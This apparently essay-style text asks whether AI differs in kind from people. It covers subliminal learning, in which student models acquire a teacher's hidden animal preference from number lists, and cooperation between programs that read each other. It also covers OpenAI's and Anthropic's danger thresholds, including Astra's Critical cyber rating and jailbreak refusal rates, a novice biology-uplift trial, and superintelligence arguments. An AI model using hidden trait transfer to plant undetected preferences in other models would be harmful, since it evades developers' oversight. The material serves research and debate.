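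In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before it trained on 10,000 answers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and in 50.4 per cent afterwards.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. Suppose that a model has only two weights, and that its answers to number puzzles depend on twice the first weight plus the second. Training it to prefer cats raises the first weight by 3 and the second by 1, so this total rises by 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The student starts with the teacher's original weights and is trained to match the teacher's numbers. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so the first rises by 2.8 and the second by 1.4, since 2 × 2.8 + 1.4 = 7. The student now has nearly the same weights as the teacher, and probably some of its preference for cats,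 though it has seen only numbers. In a model with a different starting point, other weights may control the numbers, and changing those need not affect its preference for cats.

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such training moves a student with the same starting point towards the teacher. They found no transfer between models with different starting points, so a shared start seemed necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't. They compared students of a biased teacher with controls, which trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the students whose preference for the animal was stronger than that of any control. For Pythia, a family of small language models, they found:

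| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect in the last row is small, but it isn't chance, which would rarely have produced more than 586 such students. Tang and colleagues counted 5,010. Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but it can happen without one. When the student instead saw the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word-fragment, sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage.

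Tang and colleagues also tested how the preference was passed on. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random lists that preserved only how often each number appeared. In three Pythia models, students trained on these lists still acquired 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference, but in another family of models they acquired only 5 to 36 per cent. So a student can acquire a good deal of the preference just from how often the teacher produces each number. This doesn't explain why producing certain numbers more often should go with a preference for cats, and the shared starting point may still be the reason when the effect is large.

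It is also unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The preference passed on best with additions of medium size, and not at all when they trained every weight. It also depended on the wording around the question. The student with the wolf preference had been trained with a standard opening instruction, and without it only 12.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained every weight, but in a much smaller model.

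As far as anyone knows, people don't come to love cats by reading a cat lover's lists of random numbers. A clerk could do all the calculations for the student model's training on paper, and the finished network would prefer cats, but the clerk's own taste in animals would not change. In this respect the student model differs in kind from an unaided person, though "ability" is an odd word for something neither model was trying to do.

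### Programs that read each other

Two programs can also use their ability to read each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to the public. Both gain if both share, but each would do best if only the other shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) assigns payoffs to such a game. A player who refuses to cooperate gains 1 and reduces the other's payoff by 2. Each cell of the table gives your payoff first.

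| | The other shares | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You share | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You refuse | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by 1 by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. If they played many times, each could punish the other for refusing, but they play only once.

Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it decides. Tennenholtz's program shares if the other program's text is the same as its own, and otherwise refuses. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else is refused and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. He proved that in any game, programs of this kind can support every outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if the others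 did their worst to him.

Reading makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that an ordinary equilibrium still holds if players submit programs that ignore each other, so two programs that always refuse to cooperate are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because an extra comment in one of two otherwise identical programs makes them refuse each other.

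*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) gets round this with programs that look for proofs. Each shares if it can prove that the other will share with it. Two such programs will both share, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. By this theorem, if a system of rules for proving things can prove that some statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs share. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and share, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs share. They need not have the same text, and neither ever shares with a program that refuses.

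*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler method. The program shares without running a simulation some of the time, for example one time in ten. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. If the other program uses the same method, it may simulate the first in turn, but the chain is only ten programs long on average. The last program shares without running a simulation, so the one that simulated it shares too, and so on back to the start. Against this method, a program that always refuses gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.2, less than the 2 it could get by sharing.

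People who deal with each other directly can't offer this assurance. Someone can write "I will share if you will", but nobody can read her brain to check that she means it, and she may later change her mind. Her written promise doesn't control what she does, whereas a program's text does control what the program does. AI agents still have a weaker form of the problem, because an agent could show one program and run another. A trained network also has too many weights for anyone to understand by reading them, but two agents can still compare weights or run a simulation.

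According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the nearest human counterparts are commitments that depend on each other and transparent institutions. Two people could also write their instructions on paper and give both sheets to a clerk they trust to compare them and carry them out. They need the clerk because they can't hand themselves over as text. In Tennenholtz's example, the players are people who submit programs to a shared computer. So, as in the game with entangled particles, anyone with the right equipment has the advantage.

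### Is being copied an ability?

One could object that being copied isn't something software does. A printer can copy a cookery book exactly, but this gives the book no skill that a cook lacks. Genewein and colleagues are careful about this, and describe their list as properties of digital intelligence and as "advantages (or at least differences)".

The property can still give the copies an ability. A thousand copies of an experienced agent can answer a thousand customers at once, each remembering every earlier customer. A thousand people with good notes could do the same job, but more slowly and with more misunderstandings. A clerk who works the program by hand could do it more faithfully, because all the program's information is already on her paper. A second clerk can copy her pages and carry on from the same point. The clerks can also put the pages away for a year, or average the numbers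 on two sets. The pencil-and-paper argument therefore still holds for results, because a person with paper can produce everything that copying, pausing and averaging produce.

The clerks themselves can't become copies of each other, which falls under the fourth test, whether a task depends on what the performer is made of. This limit has practical consequences when it matters who does the work. Somebody who wants her successor to keep her promises has to choose another person and trust that person to keep them, while a software agent can be succeeded by an exact copy of itself.

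### An emulated brain

A stronger objection is that a human mind could have all these advantages if it ran on a computer. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* defines a brain emulation as a computer model that aims to match a brain's parts and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. If an emulation had a person's memories and thought as she does, an engineer could copy, pause and restore it, and another program could read or simulate it before deciding whether to trust it. The difference would then be between digital and biological minds, and at least one human mind would be digital.

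Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The survey's *Research Report* gives about 300 neurons for the worm *C. elegans*, 140,000 for a fruit fly and 86 billion for a person, so a human brain has about 600,000 times as many as a fly's. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of every connection in a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. A map shows which neurons connect, but an emulation also needs to know how they behave, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that nobody has recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells in any animal. Improve the News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer* describes a model of a fly's brain that moved a simulated body. Critics replied that the model lacks important neurons for movement and can't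 learn or remember. A model of a person with the same faults would be useless for copying her memories.

To say that people could be copied in principle, then, we have to set aside the limits of present technology as well as those of time and patience. The objection also assumes that the emulation would have a mind. Searle would deny this, because he holds that running a program is never enough for understanding, and an emulation is a program. But he would say the same of the AI system, so his argument doesn't show that software has any mental ability that people lack.

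Even a perfect emulation of a person would not gain everything on the list. An engineer could average the changes in two copies of the same woman, at least while both kept the same connections, but could not average her with her husband, whose neurons have different functions and connections, just as the engineer could not average the two small networks that each worked out the size of a number.

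An artificial mind need not be digital, so the distinction between digital and biological minds isn't quite right either. Hinton describes computers that would use very little power by exploiting the quirks of their particular hardware, as a brain does. Such a machine's knowledge would work only in that machine, and would be lost when the hardware failed unless a newer machine had already learned to imitate its answers. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process", and such a machine would have to go through it with each successor, much as human teachers do with their pupils.

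## How AI developers' safety rules separate faster from new

Before an AI company can say how much protection a new model needs, it has to decide whether the model only makes existing dangers worse or creates a new one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules each have a lower level for help with harm that people can already do and a higher level for harm without precedent. In September 2026 both companies had to apply these levels to new models.

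### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a vector is a route to that harm. It reaches the Critical level if there is a real chance that it opens "a qualitatively new threat vector", one that nothing earlier closely resembles. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes that High abilities could "amplify existing pathways" to severe harm and that Critical ones could "introduce unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

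This sounds like the distinction between quantity and kind, but the thresholds for particular areas are less strict:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices to make known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or devises and carries out new strategies of attack from a general goal |
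| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

Only two of the six Critical conditions require something new: a new biological or chemical threat, or a new strategy of attack. A model can meet two others by doing known work without people. The last condition in the table requires only speed. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one between two of its earlier models, made in four weeks. That is a fifth of the usual time, which implies that such an improvement previously took about twenty weeks. Hiring more researchers might achieve the same speed, but by Amdahl's law only if less than a fifth of the work has to be done in sequence.

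OpenAI also requires the harms it tracks to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them with the tools of about 2021. Like Genewein and colleagues' 2010 standard, this uses a fixed date so that the comparison doesn't shift as tools improve. But OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people could not achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". So an attack that governments could already afford might become net new when a criminal gang could afford it too.

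### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model then in development. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. It used the same two conditions for cybersecurity as in 2025.

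OpenAI gave several reasons. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it again found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

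People can do all of this. Security researchers have won prizes at the Pwn2Own contest since 2007 for breaking into up-to-date browsers and operating systems through flaws they had discovered. OpenAI stressed that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which distinguishes it from earlier models but not from human experts. OpenAI didn't compare Astra with a human team in the announcement.

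An attack strategy that no group of people could have devised would be better evidence of a difference in kind. But OpenAI explained its finding in terms of the other condition, that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and OpenAI didn't describe any of its examples as a new strategy. The examples in the announcement come from only a few systems, and OpenAI left fuller results to a later document.

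The Critical finding therefore seems to rest on doing expert work without the experts, and potentially on a much larger scale. By the strict definition, this is a difference in quantity, though it may still be reasonable to call the threat new. If only a few hundred people can open a type of safe, its owners can rely on most of them being honest or too busy to steal. The owners lose this protection once anyone can rent a machine that opens the safe, even if the machine only does what a locksmith does. OpenAI said in 2025 that new methods of attack are especially serious partly because they are scarce.

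Speed could still produce a difference in kind, as it did for the X-29. An attacker has to use a flaw before somebody repairs it. A good human team has time to do this if repairs take weeks, but might always be too late if defenders with AI could repair flaws within minutes. Adding more people wouldn't help where each step of an attack depends on the last. OpenAI wrote in August of attacks at "unprecedented speed and scale", but in September it reported how often Astra succeeded and how much it wrote, not whether it could beat such a deadline.

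The designation affected what OpenAI did but did not keep Astra off the market. The 2025 rules required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its protections and then judged them sufficient. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch requests the model doesn't refuse, and OpenAI limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European Union's code of practice, commits the company to keep using and revising its own rules.

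### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, defines two similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 abilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model has CB-2 abilities if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

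Even Anthropic's CB-2 threshold requires only that the weapon be new. A small number of living people already have the necessary skill, so a model could cross the threshold without doing anything that humans cannot. The definition doesn't require a weapon that no human specialist could ever design, which would be a difference in kind.

Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026). The CB-1 decision is partly a precaution. Anthropic had acknowledged in the Mythos 5.1 card that it is hard to be sure whether a model passes that threshold. On CB-2, it reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities.

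Mythos 5.1 lacked new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Testers found that it kept returning to the same design however they phrased their requests. Experts scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist, and none rated it as world-leading. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

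A defensive exercise produced more favourable results. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and one team without a specialist beat a specialist's team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team used it, so the exercise did not test this. Even if they were right, the model may only have made up for a lack of training or time, since specialists already knew some things that it missed.

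Critics have focused on where Anthropic sets the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version of CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic presented the new wording as a clarification. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, replied that the new wording was a real change, because replacing a world-leading specialist is strictly harder than giving significant help. He also objected that it treats the shortage of such specialists as the only obstacle that matters.

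He has a good case that the threshold moved. In June 2026, after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but also that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the company's report, includes both statements and describes the decision as much less clear than for earlier models. Under the earlier wording, such significant help might have been enough to cross the threshold. The new wording lets testers make a more definite comparison by asking whether a model performs as well as a known kind of specialist. But it could leave out a model that greatly speeds up a team that already has such a specialist.

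The comparison also takes time and expert labour. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's finding depends on labour-intensive tests. Anthropic can avoid repeating some of them by arguing that a later model is no more capable than one it has already tested. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of an earlier model, Mowshowitz accepted this argument provided that halving the price and increasing the speed made no difference to the danger. That condition matters because a large enough difference in quantity could be dangerous even if the model's skill stayed the same.

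### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with little experience do laboratory work, something expert ratings don't show. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants had goals but no instructions for reaching them, and could try each task as often as they liked.

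The main measure was how many people completed three tasks in sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the group without it (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the work, and other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, although this could also be chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

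Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects from a fall of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after the trial because far fewer people had succeeded than they expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success in the main sequence.

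The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. A year later, the testers of Mythos 5.1 also saw that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

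The trial measured how much AI helps novices with three tasks that trained biologists already do. The five people who finished the sequence without AI showed that a novice can learn these tasks with the internet and practice. The trial is relevant to CB-1 and to OpenAI's High level for biology because both concern what novices can do with help, though making a harmless virus in a supplied laboratory is very different from making a weapon. Newer models might produce a much larger effect, but even if everyone with AI had finished the sequence, the trial couldn't show that AI creates a new skill, because people can already do every task in it.

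## Whether a mind could understand what no human could

Software would differ from people in kind if it understood something that no person could understand, however long she studied and whoever taught her. Nobody has found such a system, so the argument is about a hypothetical one. Most people who discuss it use terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three ways a mind could be far more intelligent than ours.

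### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises the three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do forty years of thinking in about a day and a half. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best at jobs they can divide. Bostrom imagines a planet with so many people that 700,000 of them are as gifted as Newton, although only one person in ten billion is. That would take 7 × 10¹⁵ people, nearly as many as it would take to match the EFF's search machine by hand.

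Both of these differ from us in quantity. The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee would not arrive at quantum theory if it lived for a thousand years, and neither would a million chimpanzees working together. If a mind were as far beyond ours as ours are beyond chimpanzees', more time and more people would not help us understand what it could.

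He also points to people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia may be good at everything else but unable to recognise or hum a simple tune. This suggests that human brains have special circuits for tunes and don't just apply general intelligence to them. There may be other useful circuits that no human brain has, and we wouldn't notice that we lacked the talents that depend on them.

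According to the guide, however, a quality superintelligence does things that humans can't do in practice, which leaves open whether they could do them in principle. Bostrom also distinguishes what a superintelligence can do directly from what it can do by first building a different kind of superintelligence. He thinks each of the three forms could eventually lead to the others, so they differ only in what they can do directly. By the same reasoning, if people can build a quality superintelligence, then equipped humanity can do whatever it does. The remaining dispute is whether a person could understand its ideas for herself.

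### Twenty poodles

A person with paper can run any program, including one for a superintelligence. She could write anything the superintelligence wrote, so its quality seems to come down to speed. Bostrom (1997) wrote in *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, that a person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper could be a superintelligence if someone sped her up and gave her the right program.

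He then gave a recipe for doing the same with dogs. A trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, using coloured lights as input and paw pushes as output. An engineer copies their brains onto an enormous computer, where the virtual dogs run up and down a tape following the instructions written on it. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but not all at once, so each step uses the answer that most of the dogs give. Any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the tape holds a program for a human genius, the dogs together produce the work that genius would.

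Bostrom meant the poodle example as a bit of fun, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that being able to run programs makes people equal to every possible mind. Poodles can run programs too, given training and supervision, but nobody would conclude that a poodle can understand quantum theory, and it would not follow that dogs and people differ only in speed. The poodles could write out a proof of a theorem without knowing they were doing mathematics.

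So the pencil-and-paper argument still implies that a person could reproduce a superintelligence's results, but it does not settle whether the person could understand what the superintelligence understands. The man in Searle's Chinese room likewise produces answers in Chinese without understanding them. If people can understand whatever a superintelligence can, it must be because they have something that poodles lack.

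### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people do have something of this sort. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. Patel's interview *David Deutsch* has him divide his argument into one half about hardware and one about software. The half about hardware runs as follows:

1. A universal machine can carry out any program, and no physical object can compute anything that such a machine can't.
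2. The human brain is universal too, apart from its limited speed and memory.
3. So brains differ from all other computers only in speed and memory.
4. People can extend both, because they can use any faster computer that somebody builds.
5. So no mind has hardware that puts its thoughts permanently out of human reach.

Step 1 is a claim about physics as well as mathematics. In an essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says the claim was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. The proof depends on the laws of physics being roughly what physicists think they are. He told Naval, a podcaster, that aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but couldn't have a better kind of computer unless quantum theory is wrong.

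Someone might object that another mind could have a special organ for ideas that we lack, as Bostrom's example of amusia suggests. Deutsch answers with the case of a person born without the part of the brain needed to feel love. That part receives signals from neighbouring parts and sends out others, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and allow the person to feel love. On this view, such an organ only performs a computation, and people could add a device to perform it for any idea they were unable to grasp.

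In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch discusses a suggestion by the astronomer Martin Rees that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help, just as pencils have for centuries. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

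Deutsch applies his view to everybody. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, at which people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked if they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with serious brain damage. He said the others lack knowledge and habits of thought, and may not want to go through the long process of acquiring them. He gave the example of his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to learn it.

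### Paper, memory and understanding

Much of this argument is convincing about hardware, since every computer's memory is finite, as a person's is. But step 4 changes what we are comparing. If a woman needs an implant the size of a warehouse to follow a superintelligence's thoughts, the implant is doing most of the understanding. Deutsch would say that she has grown to include it. But if people may add any hardware, the answer is as trivial as it was for equipped humanity.

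Without an implant, the person has her brain and her paper. One estimate, from measurements in rats, is that each of the brain's 100 trillion connections can store about 4.7 bits. That gives

10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes.

The certificate for the Pythagorean triples takes up almost 200 terabytes, so by this estimate nobody could memorise it, even by forgetting everything else. Writing it on paper would solve the storage problem, since a reader could look up any line when she needed it.

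It is less clear that paper solves the problem of attention. People can keep only about four or five items in mind at once. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues showed people graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others, so participants couldn't consider the variables one at a time. Participants did worse with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

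Suppose a theory depends on how thirty ideas work together, and every combination of them matters. Five ideas can combine in 31 ways, but thirty can combine in over a billion. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 340 years to go through the combinations on paper, and by the end she might have the right answer without understanding why it was right, while a mind that could attend to all thirty ideas at once might understand why.

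People can work around a small working memory by combining several ideas into one. A beginner at algebra has to think about each symbol in an equation, while an experienced physicist takes in the whole equation as a single familiar object and has attention to spare for the next one. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but mathematicians understand such spaces quite well through algebra. If every theory can be organized into pieces like this, with only a few to consider at each level, then a small working memory only slows people's learning, but nobody has shown that every theory can be.

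Time also affects learning and calculation differently. Turing's clerk can hand over her work in a note, but a student who has spent sixty years on a theory that takes two hundred to master can't hand over her partial understanding in the same way. Her successor has better textbooks but still has to start again. The strict definition of a difference in kind sets aside lifespan, so this doesn't count against Deutsch. It does mean that a succession of mortal people may never understand something that one immortal person could.

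The more serious gap in the argument is that being able to compute everything doesn't imply being able to explain everything. A mobile phone is universal in the same sense as a brain, and it understands nothing. Deutsch agrees, and says that software turns a computer into an explainer. The universality of the brain's hardware therefore shows at most that a brain could run a program that can explain everything. Whether people actually have such a program is a separate question.

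Deutsch thinks so because some systems become universal in a single jump. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get too large for the old ones, whereas ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. He thinks explanation is similar and that humans have made the jump. But a system can be universal for one purpose and not for another. The same ten digits can't express one third as a finite decimal. People may likewise be able to come up with endless explanations of one sort and none of another.

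A person can also believe in limits on human understanding without believing in the supernatural. A cat can't understand quantum theory, but nobody thinks this makes electrons supernatural or inexplicable. Rees need only say that some explanations are beyond us in the same way. Deutsch would answer that the cases differ because we can explain things and a cat can't. That may be right, but it assumes that a mind understands either everything or nothing, which is the point in dispute.

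Deutsch told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the ape's hardware is good enough, and it lacks the program. But an ape can't acquire the program by studying, and we would hardly say that apes can understand quantum theory because a surgeon could rebuild them until they did. If people needed the same surgery to understand a superintelligence, they would fail the third test, which is whether a human could learn the skill.

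A superintelligence could provide some evidence by trying to teach us its best ideas, as AlphaZero's designers tried to do with four grandmasters. If people learned those ideas, that would support Deutsch. If they failed, he could still say that they weren't motivated enough or that the lessons were bad, and it is hard to imagine a failure that he would have to accept as evidence against his view. Similarly, someone who expects there to be a theory that no human could understand can always say that the ideas people did learn were the easy ones.

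### LeCun and Hassabis

Two of the best-known people in AI publicly argued a version of this question in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

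Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". He acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but was more impressed that they had invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

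LeCun and three colleagues answered him in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since a programmer can now write a much stronger program without great difficulty. They think our intelligence seems general to us only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal machine. Even if it were, they say, finite memory, time and attention would limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

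The sliver is tiny. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules that take ten yes-or-no inputs and give a yes or a no, and that number has more than three hundred digits. Most rules follow no pattern, so the only way to store one is to list its answer for every combination of inputs. With fifty inputs, that list takes 2⁵⁰ bits, more than twice the estimated capacity of a brain.

But a program on the largest computer in the world can also represent only a negligible fraction of these rules. Counting rules therefore shows that people aren't general in an absolute sense, but not that software can understand anything they can't. To show that, Goldfeder and colleagues would need to identify a rule that software can represent and people can't.

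Goldfeder and colleagues give chess and echolocation as examples. Many animals echolocate far better than people, but some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, so that difference is partly a matter of practice. In chess, they are right that no person could learn to search as many positions in her head as the stronger program does. No one disputes this, but a person with paper could work through the program's calculations.

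Hassabis allowed people unlimited time and memory, while LeCun was talking about a person at a chessboard. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people could adapt to every computable task even with time and resources, but their reasons are the limits of memory, time and attention, which Hassabis had set aside. Neither side gave a reason to think that learning to do something always brings understanding, or that it doesn't.

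Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AI developers should stop aiming at human-like generality. They propose systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot. This is a sensible goal for engineers, whether humans could never do those things or only couldn't do them in the time available.

### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers have argued that humans can never grasp particular truths. The British philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand the theory. The theory may be true and perfectly natural, and another type of mind might find it easy.

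McGinn thought that humans can't understand how brains produce consciousness. He assumed that some property of the brain explains it, and asked how we could discover that property. We can learn about our experiences by introspection, but not about the brain. When we study the brain, even with the best instruments, we observe only things in space, such as cells and currents, and an experience of red isn't something we could observe there. McGinn argued that we can't infer the property from these observations either, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts.

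The linguist Noam Chomsky had reached a similar view through a more general argument. He divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which may be beyond them. He reasoned that whatever makes a creature good at some things makes it bad at others. The genes that give a human embryo arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. If people have an inborn capacity for making scientific theories, it should have limits too. A rat can learn complicated mazes, but Chomsky says it will never learn one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't have the idea of a prime number.

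McGinn's last step is the weakest part of his argument. Physicists have often introduced concepts very unlike anything they could see, such as fields and the amplitudes of quantum theory, because nothing more familiar fitted the evidence. People can also report what they feel while somebody measures their brains, and those reports are evidence about experience. An explanation that had to fit both the reports and the measurements wouldn't be limited to concepts suited to the measurements.

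Daniel Dennett made a different objection to both of them in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey isn't baffled by the nature of electrons, because it can't understand the question. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, so they aren't in the monkey's position. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with animals, though it doesn't prove that everyone who can ask a question can reach the answer. There may also be questions that nobody has thought to ask, and with those people would be closest to the monkey's position.

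Chomsky's point about inborn capacities is sound, but people can sometimes learn things without an inborn capacity for them. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese grammar, along with invented rules of a kind no human language has, such as putting the word for "no" after the third word of any sentence. The participants learned both. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language, increased as they mastered the real rules but not the invented ones, so they seem to have learned the invented rules in some other way. Counting to three is easy, though, and the study doesn't show that people can compensate for every gap in their inborn capacities.

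Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that believers in closure conflate two claims. The first is that people might be unable to represent a true theory at all, and the second is that they might be able to write it down, test it and use it but never find it satisfying. Quantum theory is arguably an example of the second. Physicists use it every day with great success but still disagree about what it means, a century after its discovery. If we have only the second kind of limit, then people with instruments and mathematics could do a great deal with a theory that never made intuitive sense to them.

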